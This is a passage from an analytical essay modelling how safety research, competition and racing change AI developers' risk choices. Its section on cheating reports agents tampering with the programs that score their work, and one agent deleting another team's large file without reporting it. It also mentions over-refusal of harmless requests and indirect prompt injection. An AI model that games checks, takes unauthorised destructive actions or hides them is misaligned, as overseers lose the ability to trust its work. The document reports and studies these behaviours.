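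The developer's payoff becomes s × f(s) × h(s). Around the old choice, s × f(s) is nearly flat because that choice maximized it, so a small change in safety affects the payoff only through h. Chosen safety rises if h is larger at slightly safer designs, stays the same if h is constant, and falls if h is larger at riskier designs. The size of the breakthrough doesn't affect the direction. Tripling performance at every safety level leaves the choice unchanged, while a gain of a few percent raises chosen safety if the percentage gain is larger for safer designs.

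The table applies the rule to three changes. Each starts from p = 1 - s, where the developer chose s = 0.5 and p = 0.5.

| New frontier | h at s = 0.4 | h at s = 0.5 | h at s = 0.6 | Chosen safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2(1 - s) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| p = (1 - s)^0.5 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| p = (1 - s)(2 - s) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Doubling performance at every safety level leaves chosen safety at 0.5. The square-root frontier improves every design, but safer ones most. A developer that stayed at s = 0.5 would see its performance rise to 0.71, but it prefers to give up some of that gain for more safety, and it ends with more of both than it started with. The last frontier improves riskier designs most, so the developer reduces safety to 0.42 and gets performance of 0.91.

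The last two breakthroughs each raise the developer's payoff from 0.25 to 0.385, but the chance of disaster is 33% after one and 58% after the other. The developer has no reason to prefer funding the safer research, so an outside funder who cares about the difference can't leave the choice to the developer.

A breakthrough pushes a developer further toward performance if the developer also suffers a loss when disaster strikes, because the breakthrough enlarges the prize but not the loss. With a loss of 0.5 on the straight frontier, the developer chose s = 0.75, and doubling performance everywhere lowered this to 0.625. To keep it at 0.75, the breakthrough would have to favour safer designs, with h rising by about 0.027 for every 0.01 of extra safety.

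### Curves that bow outward or inward

On a frontier that bows outward, a developer can gain a lot of safety while giving up little performance until near the end, where the last bit of safety takes away most of the performance. On one that bows inward, the first bit of safety takes away the most performance. The curve p = (1 - s)^a bows outward if a is below 1 and inward if a is above 1.

| a | Performance at s = 0.25 | at s = 0.5 | at s = 0.75 | at s = 0.9 | Chosen safety |
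|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Chosen safety on these curves is 1/(1 + a), so the developer chooses less safety the more the curve bows inward. At a = 4 it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means accepting an 80% chance of disaster.

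A developer chooses more safety when the frontier bows outward, but the bow doesn't make the developer use new gains for safety. Chosen safety changes when research changes how much the curve bends. If research instead halves the risk at every level of performance, then for any value of a, it multiplies performance by the same factor at every level of safety, and the developer's choice of safety stays the same. The developer at a = 0.25 gets 19% more performance and stays at s = 0.80, while the one at a = 2 gets four times the performance and stays at s = 0.33.

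The rule about h assumes that the payoff has a single peak. That holds for every curve in the table, but a frontier that bows inward sharply enough can produce two peaks. Designs that are equally valuable to the developer lie on a curve p = c/s, where c is a constant, and this curve also bows inward. The payoff has two peaks when the frontier dips below such a curve between two points where they meet, because the designs in the middle are then worth less than those on either side.

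Suppose a company can build a fast agent with safety s = 0.3 and performance p = 1, a half-supervised agent with s = 0.6 and p = 0.4, or a fully supervised agent with s = 0.9 and p = 0.32. The half-supervised agent might perform this poorly if asking permission for half of its actions interrupts the user almost as much as asking for all of them. The payoffs, s × p, are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.288, so the company builds the fast agent. Research then raises the fully supervised agent's performance by 6%, to p = 0.34. Its payoff rises to 0.306, and the company's chosen safety jumps from 0.3 to 0.9.

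The rule would have predicted no change, since nothing improved near s = 0.3. If the fast agent then gets 3% better, its payoff rises to 0.309 and the company switches back to it. On a frontier like this, years of safety research might appear to achieve nothing until one modest improvement changes the company's choice, and an equally modest gain in capability could reverse it.

### A limit on useful performance

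A performance limit changes which designs can improve. In the earlier example with a limit of p = 0.6, the developer reaches the limit at s = 0.5. As safety knowledge K then rises from 1.2 to 2, performance at s = 0.5 stays at 0.60, but performance at s = 0.6 rises from 0.48 to 0.60, a gain of 25%. Chosen safety rises because h is larger on the safer side.

Trammell's developer with b = 1 would rather go without the system than suffer the disaster. Its chance of no disaster is e^(-c/K), where c is capability. Suppose capability cannot exceed 1, and compare what happens before and after the developer reaches that limit.

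| Safety knowledge | Capability chosen | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| K = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| K = 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| K = 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| K = 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

Risk depends on the ratio of capability to safety knowledge, c/K. At K = 1, the developer builds nothing, so there is no risk. As K rises from 1 to 2, building becomes worthwhile and capability grows proportionally faster than K, which raises the ratio from 0 to 0.5. Beyond K = 2, capability stays at 1, so further increases in K lower the ratio. The chance of no disaster is 0.72 at K = 1.5 and does not return to that level until K = 3. It reaches 0.99 at about K = 100.

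With a higher limit on capability, the chance of no disaster falls over a longer range of K and reaches a lower minimum. If the limit is 3, the chance falls until K = 4, where it is 0.47, and recovers only to 0.74 by K = 10.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical whenever capability has a limit. He sees it in the history of flying, where safety improvements first led to more crashes by making flying popular and later greatly reduced crashes per flight. He suspects that distance from the limit also explains much of why risk compensation seems stronger in stock-car racing, where a little more speed can win the race, than in ordinary driving.

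He also finds the abrupt stop at the limit suspicious, because it implies that a developer puts all of each advance into capability until some point and none of it afterwards. More plausibly, extra capability gradually becomes less valuable, so the developer always has a little to gain from adding more.

The U-shape remains after that change. If capability is worth c - c²/4, which rises ever more slowly until it peaks at c = 2, the chance of no disaster falls from 1.00 at K = 1 to 0.75 at about K = 3, then climbs to 0.85 at K = 10. The trough is shallower, but the recovery is slower because capability still grows, from 1.10 at K = 4 to 1.61 at K = 10.

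Nobody knows where AI developers are on this curve. A company that makes a chatbot for train times may already have little left to gain, but one trying to build systems that could do most human work has much more to gain. For the second company, the model predicts that safety research raises risk for some time before lowering it.

### Cheaper computing power

Chips and electricity go into safe and unsafe designs alike, so a fall in their price is a breakthrough that nobody aimed at safety or at performance. Jensen and colleagues model two companies that buy computing power and divide it between the two. They measure safety as the odds of avoiding disaster, o = s/(1 - s), so a 75% chance of no disaster means odds of 3. Their production functions are:

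o = A × X_s^α × p^(-θ)

p = B × X_p^β

X_s and X_p are the amounts of computing power used for safety and for performance. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve as each gets more computing power, and A and B are constants. The exponent θ sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance grows, so a large θ means a large safety tax.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that, when the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ exceeds α/β, and makes it more likely if θ is below α/β.

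An example without rivals shows why. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a company uses four times as much computing power for each purpose. Performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. With θ = 1.5, odds of 3 fall to about 2.1, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 75% to 68%. With θ = 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.2 and the chance to 81%.

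When θ is above the threshold, cheaper computing power makes systems more dangerous even if companies keep dividing it between safety and performance as they did before. To hold the odds at 3 with θ = 1.5, a company that uses four times as much computing power for performance would have to use eight times as much for safety. If safety began with 20% of the total, its share would have to rise to a third.

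θ can even be negative, if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars, since people are unlikely to buy one that isn't both safe and good at driving. Cheaper computing power then helps safety.

The condition on θ concerns whether the computing power needed for a given level of safety grows faster or slower than the computing power behind performance. If model size stands in for the computing power behind performance, Canale's text classifiers are on the side where cheaper chips help, because their safety needs grew more slowly than their size, while the largest language models in Canale's pilot are close to the threshold. Neither result measures the chance of a disaster, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied how safety scales with computing power far less than how performance does.

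*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, uses the model to argue that if safety research will need a growing share of computing power as systems improve, raising the price of that power probably helps. This is one argument for slower AI development. But the summary describes price changes alone as not very promising. A discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably do more, because it rewards safety directly.

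### What safety training takes from capability

Nobody has plotted the real frontier, because nobody can measure a system's chance of disaster. Researchers use a narrower measure, the change in a model's scores on ordinary tests after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score before that training minus the score after it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only losses, so a model that improves has a tax of zero. The choice of definition matters when results are mixed. If one test score drops by three points and another rises by three, the average tax is zero under the first definition and 1.5 points under the second, applied to each test separately.

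*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand manipulated images. Later work found that training on human feedback made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In 2025, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied delegation) trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on two sets of safety examples. The model lost more general capability as it became safer.

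*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how training a model to reason better can also erode its earlier safety training. A developer that then restores the safety loses some of the new reasoning ability.

A few results from one model can show that the frontier slopes down, but they show little about how it bends. The best hint comes from studies that vary the amount of safety training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a small share of safety examples makes models refuse more dangerous requests with little loss on standard tests. Too many safety examples make them refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. At least for refusals, this pattern fits a frontier that bows outward, where early gains in safety reduce performance only a little and later gains reduce it much more.

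Several groups have tried to remove the alignment tax. At each step of training, Sun and colleagues compute one change to the model's internal numbers that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they subtract the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. Young's geometric account of the tax suggests why this could work, since changes at right angles don't interfere with each other.

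The angle between the two changes determines how much of the safety change remains. About 87% remains at 120 degrees, but only half at 150 degrees. To keep more of it, Sun and colleagues protect the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, which probably leaves the abilities that conflict most with safety less well protected. The guarantee against damage also holds only approximately, for small steps. The researchers report better safety and fewer needless refusals in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, with general reasoning intact.

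*QA-LIGN* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that scores an answer on several separate questions instead of giving it a single grade. Its model became safer and scored 4.09% higher than the untreated model on a test of school mathematics. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from, and finds only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low safety tax, and it counts the difficulty of fitting the method into an existing training process as part of that tax. But *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) says the tax is still significant despite many efforts to reduce it.

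If these methods work as reported, they improve the model that has had safety training and leave the untreated model as it was. In the rule's terms, h is 1 at the risky end and above 1 at safer designs, so a developer whose payoff is safety times performance should choose more safety. This is the opposite of a breakthrough that makes dangerous capability easier to reach.

How far the results carry over is uncertain, partly because many studies treat refusal as a stand-in for safety. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the burden of safety training by comparing four open models with copies that have had a single internal direction associated with refusing removed. Most of the model's abilities survive the removal, so the comparison can be made even when no version from before safety training is available. But it measures the burden of refusing, and a model that refuses bad requests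 may still delete a user's files. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that finding refusal in a few components of some models doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter attached at the end.

### How often leading models cheat

Tests of agents at work come closer to the failures that might lead to a disaster. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures the share of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

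| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models on the market and among those that cheat least. If all developers were on the same frontier, the most capable models should cheat most, unless their developers had given up something else, such as low running costs. Some developers are therefore probably inside the frontier and could reduce cheating without losing capability. The difference in cheating between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also suggests that one company can cut cheating a great deal from one version to the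 next.

A cheap, fast model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't necessarily inside the frontier, because low cost is part of performance. Companies also don't share all their methods, so what is attainable for OpenAI may not be attainable for Google or xAI. The smaller differences are unreliable. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which nearly reaches GPT-6.2 Sol's result at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other, but is far from the figures at the bottom of the table.

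The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation when it looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The rate didn't rise or fall steadily across successive OpenAI models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and "not just raw capability". That supports the idea that cheating isn't simply an unavoidable result of making a model stronger.

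Developers can't find out by asking their models, either. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some acknowledged the action but called it allowed.

Cheating is also only one part of safety, and a company can be ahead on one part and behind on another. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. But Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

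A developer inside the frontier doesn't behave as the rule about h predicts, because it hasn't maximized its payoff. It can improve both safety and performance by adopting an existing method. New research that pushes the frontier further out may do little for it until it learns to use earlier research.

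## How rivals' reactions change the result

A developer that gives up some performance for safety may also lose customers if a rival chooses performance instead. Safety breakthroughs tend to reach several companies at once, and each has to guess how the others will use them.

### Two developers in a contest

Suppose two identical developers compete for a market worth 1. Both face the frontier p = 1 - s. If either system causes a disaster, both developers get nothing. Otherwise each gets a share of the market that depends on how its performance compares with its rival's. The first developer's expected payoff is:

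s₁ × s₂ × p₁^g / (p₁^g + p₂^g)

The exponent g is contest sharpness. A developer whose system performs 25% better than its rival's gets 56% of the market if g = 1, 61% if g = 2 and 71% if g = 4.

When the first developer raises s₁ slightly, the chance of no disaster rises at a proportional rate of 1/s₁. Its performance falls at a proportional rate of 1/(1 - s₁). Its market share falls at g times that rate, multiplied by the rival's share, because a developer that already holds most of the market has little more to win from performance. Identical developers hold half each, so each stops adding safety when:

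1/s = g / (2(1 - s))

This gives s = 2/(2 + g). Suppose research then changes the frontier to p = (1 - s)^0.5, which improves safer designs most. As safety rises, performance now falls half as fast in proportional terms, and developers choose s = 4/(4 + g).

| Contest sharpness | Chosen safety before | Chance of no disaster | Chosen safety after | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
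| g = 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| g = 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The chance of no disaster is the square of chosen safety, because both systems have to be safe. The breakthrough raises chosen safety in every row, but developers in the sharpest contest still choose only 0.50 after it, less than the 0.67 chosen in the mildest contest before it. Bending the frontier this way has the same effect as halving g, so a sharper contest can cancel the gain. If g rises from 2 to 4 while researchers are working on the breakthrough, chosen safety ends at 0.50, where it began.

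A breakthrough that doubles performance at every level of safety doesn't change either developer's choice of safety, however intense the competition, because their market shares stay the same. A lone developer also kept its old level of safety after such a breakthrough, but its payoff doubled. With two developers, neither gains anything, and any benefit goes to customers.

Each developer also responds to what the other does. At g = 2 on the original frontier, if one developer cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.30, the other's best reply is to cut its own safety too, but only to about 0.45.

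Military competition seems to follow the same pattern. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to use a dangerous new technology and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. A milder contest would not remove all the pressure to race, which Gan splits into impatience for profits, the danger that a company's speed creates for others, and the contest itself.

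### Where competition cancels a breakthrough

The model by Trager and colleagues describes how competition between companies could cancel a safety gain, leaving AI systems as risky as before. A technical breakthrough at first makes systems safer at any given level of performance. It also makes more capable systems, which used to be too dangerous, worth building. A company that builds one can take business from a rival that doesn't, so both end up building them. Modeling Cooperation contrasts this with seat belts and bicycle helmets, whose users usually offset only part of the safety benefit by taking more risk. It notes that harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation also make developers more likely to offset the benefit.

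As with a lone developer, the gains last once the developers reach the performance limit. The limit also changes how much competition matters. Suppose the two developers face the frontier p = K(1 - s), where K is safety knowledge, and performance can't exceed 0.6.

| Safety knowledge | Chosen safety at g = 1 | at g = 2 | at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| K = 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
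| K = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| K = 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| K = 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Developers in the sharpest contest are at the limit from the start, so they use every advance to increase safety. Those in the mildest contest have room to improve performance, and their safety doesn't change until K reaches 1.8. From then on all three pairs choose the same safety, because a developer at the limit can't outdo its rival by taking more risk. This is the logic behind Modeling Cooperation's finding that safety research may help most where companies care least about safety. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps researchers raise the limit. If it does, companies will take on some of the risk again, though Modeling Cooperation expects them to take on less than companies far from the limit would.

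Trager's team thinks a breakthrough is highly unlikely to increase total risk. In their model, it can do so only if it helps at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the contest. A uniform breakthrough, which leaves safety unchanged, can't increase risk in the two-developer example. But neither developer in that example had any reason to hold back completely, since a developer with no performance gets none of the market. Trammell's lone developer could choose not to build the system at all, and better safety research gave it a reason to build.

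### Rivals that were holding back

Competitors in a race can also show that kind of restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to be first to use a new technology for military or political advantage. All three also worked on the Trager model, but here they find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous under quite ordinary conditions.

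Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up a level in any period. It can use the most capable version of the technology that its knowledge allows, use a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race and the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

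In the main example, enmity is 0.3, and one state (the leader) starts at level 2 while the other (the laggard) starts at level 1. The less capable version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the risk of the most capable version is below about 17%, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state gains by abandoning alone) is for both to use it immediately. Above about 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above about 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and the two use only the less capable version if the laggard catches up.

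The table shows the least dangerous equilibrium in each case. The last column gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the example's settings.

| Risk of the most capable version | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, and use the less capable version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the less capable version and the laggard waits, but both use the most capable one if they draw level | 9% |
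| 16% | Both use the most capable version at once | 17% |
| 5% | Both use the most capable version at once | 5% |

When the risk is 21%, both states wait for better knowledge. A safety improvement that lowers the risk to 16% leads them to stop waiting, which makes a disaster about four times as likely. Even lowering the risk to 5% leaves the race slightly more dangerous than it was at 21%.

These results depend on the example. States choose between a few distinct versions of the technology, so their behaviour jumps where it might otherwise shift gradually. A race at 21% could also go worse than the table suggests, because the states might fall into a more reckless equilibrium. And the waiting depends on low enmity. With enmity at 0.6, the states are willing to use the most capable version at higher levels of risk, so more safety improvements reach a technology that they were going to use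 anyway. Stafford and colleagues conclude that reducing the risk is more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, much as Modeling Cooperation found for careless companies. (Lower enmity never makes the race itself more dangerous.)

Stafford and colleagues apply the argument to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly because they fear horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough even though substantial danger remains. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it has greatly reduced the risk, or concentrate on a less powerful version so that states choose it instead.

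They also find that a rival that is moderately behind can be the most dangerous. If enmity is high and its older technology still has a decent chance of winning, it gambles. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, so the danger falls. A rival too weak to win by gambling waits, which makes a wide gap safer. Their main findings also hold with more than two states and when no level of knowledge is completely safe.

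### More rivals and more resources

Adding rivals to the two-developer example lowers the safety each developer chooses. With n identical developers, each chooses n/(n + g(n - 1)). At g = 2, this is 0.50 with two developers, 0.43 with three and 0.38 with five. The chance that none of them causes a disaster falls much faster, from 25% with two developers to 8% with three, because more systems could go wrong.

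Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that must divide their resources between getting to AGI first and making it safe. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and raises the risk that AGI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of companies is below a critical level and raises the risk when the number is above it.

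Below the critical number, a company expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, companies keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

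A safety technique that also frees up computing power gives each company something like extra resources. In this model, it would make AGI safer if few companies are competing and more dangerous if many are. The effect reverses at a certain number of companies in the model, but nobody has worked out whether today's AI industry is above or below that number. Dziuda suggests that policymakers limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as capability.

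In the model in *The Suicide Region* (2025), a catastrophe shared by both rivals cancels out of their payoffs, so its size doesn't deter them from racing. The paper proposes private liability high enough to make waiting worth something again.

Economists disagree about whether extra competitors always make a race worse. Polborn, one of the three who studied the AGI race, had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. The effect of mergers on safety therefore depends on which model is closer to the AI industry.

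Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that one company can sometimes make everyone safer by committing to caution. The same happens in the two-developer example. At g = 2, each developer chooses s = 0.50 and has an expected payoff of 0.125. If one can bind itself to s = 0.70, the other does best by raising its safety to about 0.59. The cautious developer's market share drops to 35%, but its payoff rises to 0.144 because the market is much more likely to survive. Its rival gains more, with a payoff of 0.269. The commitment has to be credible, since the cautious developer would gain by cutting its safety once its rival had raised its own.

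### Racing and pacing

Companies can also react to each other over time, which gives them another reason for restraint. If one company slows down and its rival follows, both may end up better off. Fudenberg and Koh study when that can happen in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026 as the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development.

In one model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed v, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Otherwise, neither is in danger. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

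The firms can pace, meaning that both advance exactly as fast as safety research does, or race. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

(1 - v)(α - β) and (1 - v)α

If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are possible. Suppose α = 2 and β = 1, and the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the safety line. Raising v, the speed of safety research, from 0.5 to 0.9 then lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that paces gives up less of the growth it would have had by racing when safety research moves nearly as fast as the firm could.

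But safety research can't always end the race. If the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as capability pulls ahead of safety, whether racing is an equilibrium depends on how steeply the danger grows. With a discount rate of 3, racing stops being an equilibrium at a steepness of about 7.5 if safety research is half as fast as racing (v = 0.5), and at about 4 if it is almost as fast. Below 4, racing remains an equilibrium at any speed of safety research short of the maximum. Better research moved both developers to a new choice in the two-developer contest, but here it can leave two stable outcomes, and the firms may be stuck in the worse one.

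In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms that start level earn 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing together and 0.345 by racing. Suppose one firm has a small lead, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it earns 0.340, slightly less than it would by racing throughout. It could earn much more if the rival slowed down too, but it can't make the rival do so.

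Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new model for a while before releasing it can race and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, the firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Research that lets firms check each other's internal models could therefore improve safety as much as research on the models themselves.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a delay, each prefers to stop second, and the technology goes further than either wants. If monitoring is slow, the firms may never stop. They may also race to disaster if each thinks the other is too likely to keep going whatever happens. Neither model lets firms do their own safety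 research, so neither can show whether a firm would cut its safety work when outside research speeds up.

### People in a race

These models assume that developers choose by calculation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

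Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all of the player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. A player's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

The rules rewarded mutual caution but gave each player a reason to abandon it. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always chose safe development earned 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose unsafe development just once, against a rival who never did, would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback and could expect about 99 units.

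The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

If a lower maximum risk stands for a safety breakthrough, participants' extra risk-taking offset very little of it. A winner who chose unsafe development at their group's average rate faced a setback risk of about 51% in the 90% group and about 6% in the 10% group. If the 10% group had been as cautious as the 90% group, its risk would still have been nearly 6%. The 10% group may not really have been more reckless. It was added later, its members came from a different mix of countries, and the difference in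 recklessness was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for people's backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In one of the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned, the rival's last move had a smaller effect, just short of statistical significance.

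The experiment leaves out much of what makes AI dangerous, because a setback hurt only the player who caused it and nobody had to weigh harm to a rival or to the public. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. They do suggest that a company's choice between safety and speed may depend more on what its competitor just did than on the exact size of the risk. If so, an announcement by one company could matter more than a modest technical advance. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading AI models played the same race and followed more extreme policies than people had, so simulations with AI players are a poor guide to what people would do.

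### When only careful companies adopt safety research

The models mostly assume that a breakthrough reaches every developer alike, but some advocates of more AI policy work argue that it won't. They expect that when researchers show companies need an additional safeguard, careful companies will adopt it and slow down, while careless ones carry on. Companies with more capable models attract more investment and can use those models to speed up their research, so a small lead grows. Safety research without regulation, they argue, therefore puts the most reckless company ahead.

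Suppose a careful company chooses s = 0.8 and a careless one chooses s = 0.4, on the frontier p = 1 - s with g = 2. Each company's chance of winning is its share in the earlier formula, and only the winner's system is widely used. The careful company wins 10% of the time, and the winning system avoids disaster 44% of the time. New research then persuades the careful company to raise s to 0.9. Its chance of winning drops below 3%, and the winning system avoids disaster only 41% of the time.

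The result reverses if the research reduces how much performance a company gives up for safety. Suppose both companies keep their old levels of safety, and the frontier becomes p = (1 - s)^0.5. The careful company's chance of winning rises to 25%, and the chance that the winning system avoids disaster rises to 50%. If only the careful company adopts the new technique, these chances are 36% and 54%. Uneven adoption then helps, because the careful company gains performance and its rival doesn't. The argument against safety research therefore applies to work that adds to what a careful company must do, but not to work that reduces the performance it loses to its existing safety measures.

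A careless company may also adopt more safety measures than the argument assumes. Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, argues that companies tend to accept a measure more readily if it sacrifices little usefulness, and if the careless company is already at its performance limit, the whole gain goes into safety.

It is also doubtful that careful companies fall behind. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, the agents that cheated least ran on some of the most capable models. That doesn't prove the two companies concerned are more careful in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety work has made them fall behind. Polborn's model gives a different reason for doubt, because in it the most reckless player alone determines how far everyone goes. Research that changes only the careful players' attitudes therefore wouldn't make the race any better or worse.

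People who make the uneven-adoption argument want governments to enforce safety standards on every company. The two-developer example supports them on that point. If a rule held both developers at s = 0.80 with g = 2, each would keep half the market and have an expected payoff of 0.32, compared with 0.125 when they compete freely. Bueno de Mesquita's team sees this as one reason AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

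## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI agents

A firm has its own reason to pay for human review only if reviewers catch enough errors. At a 5% error rate, the insurance claims firm described earlier breaks even on a $2 review if reviewers catch 40% of the errors. If they catch 60%, the firm gains $1 on every claim it reviews. If they catch 10%, it loses $1.50, and pressure from a cheaper rival or a cost-cutting manager will end the reviews. Measured catch rates range from below 40% to above it.

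### Programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them with. On two tasks the agent wrote correct code. On two it made a mistake that failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing to the problem. On the last two it left a defect that broke one requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

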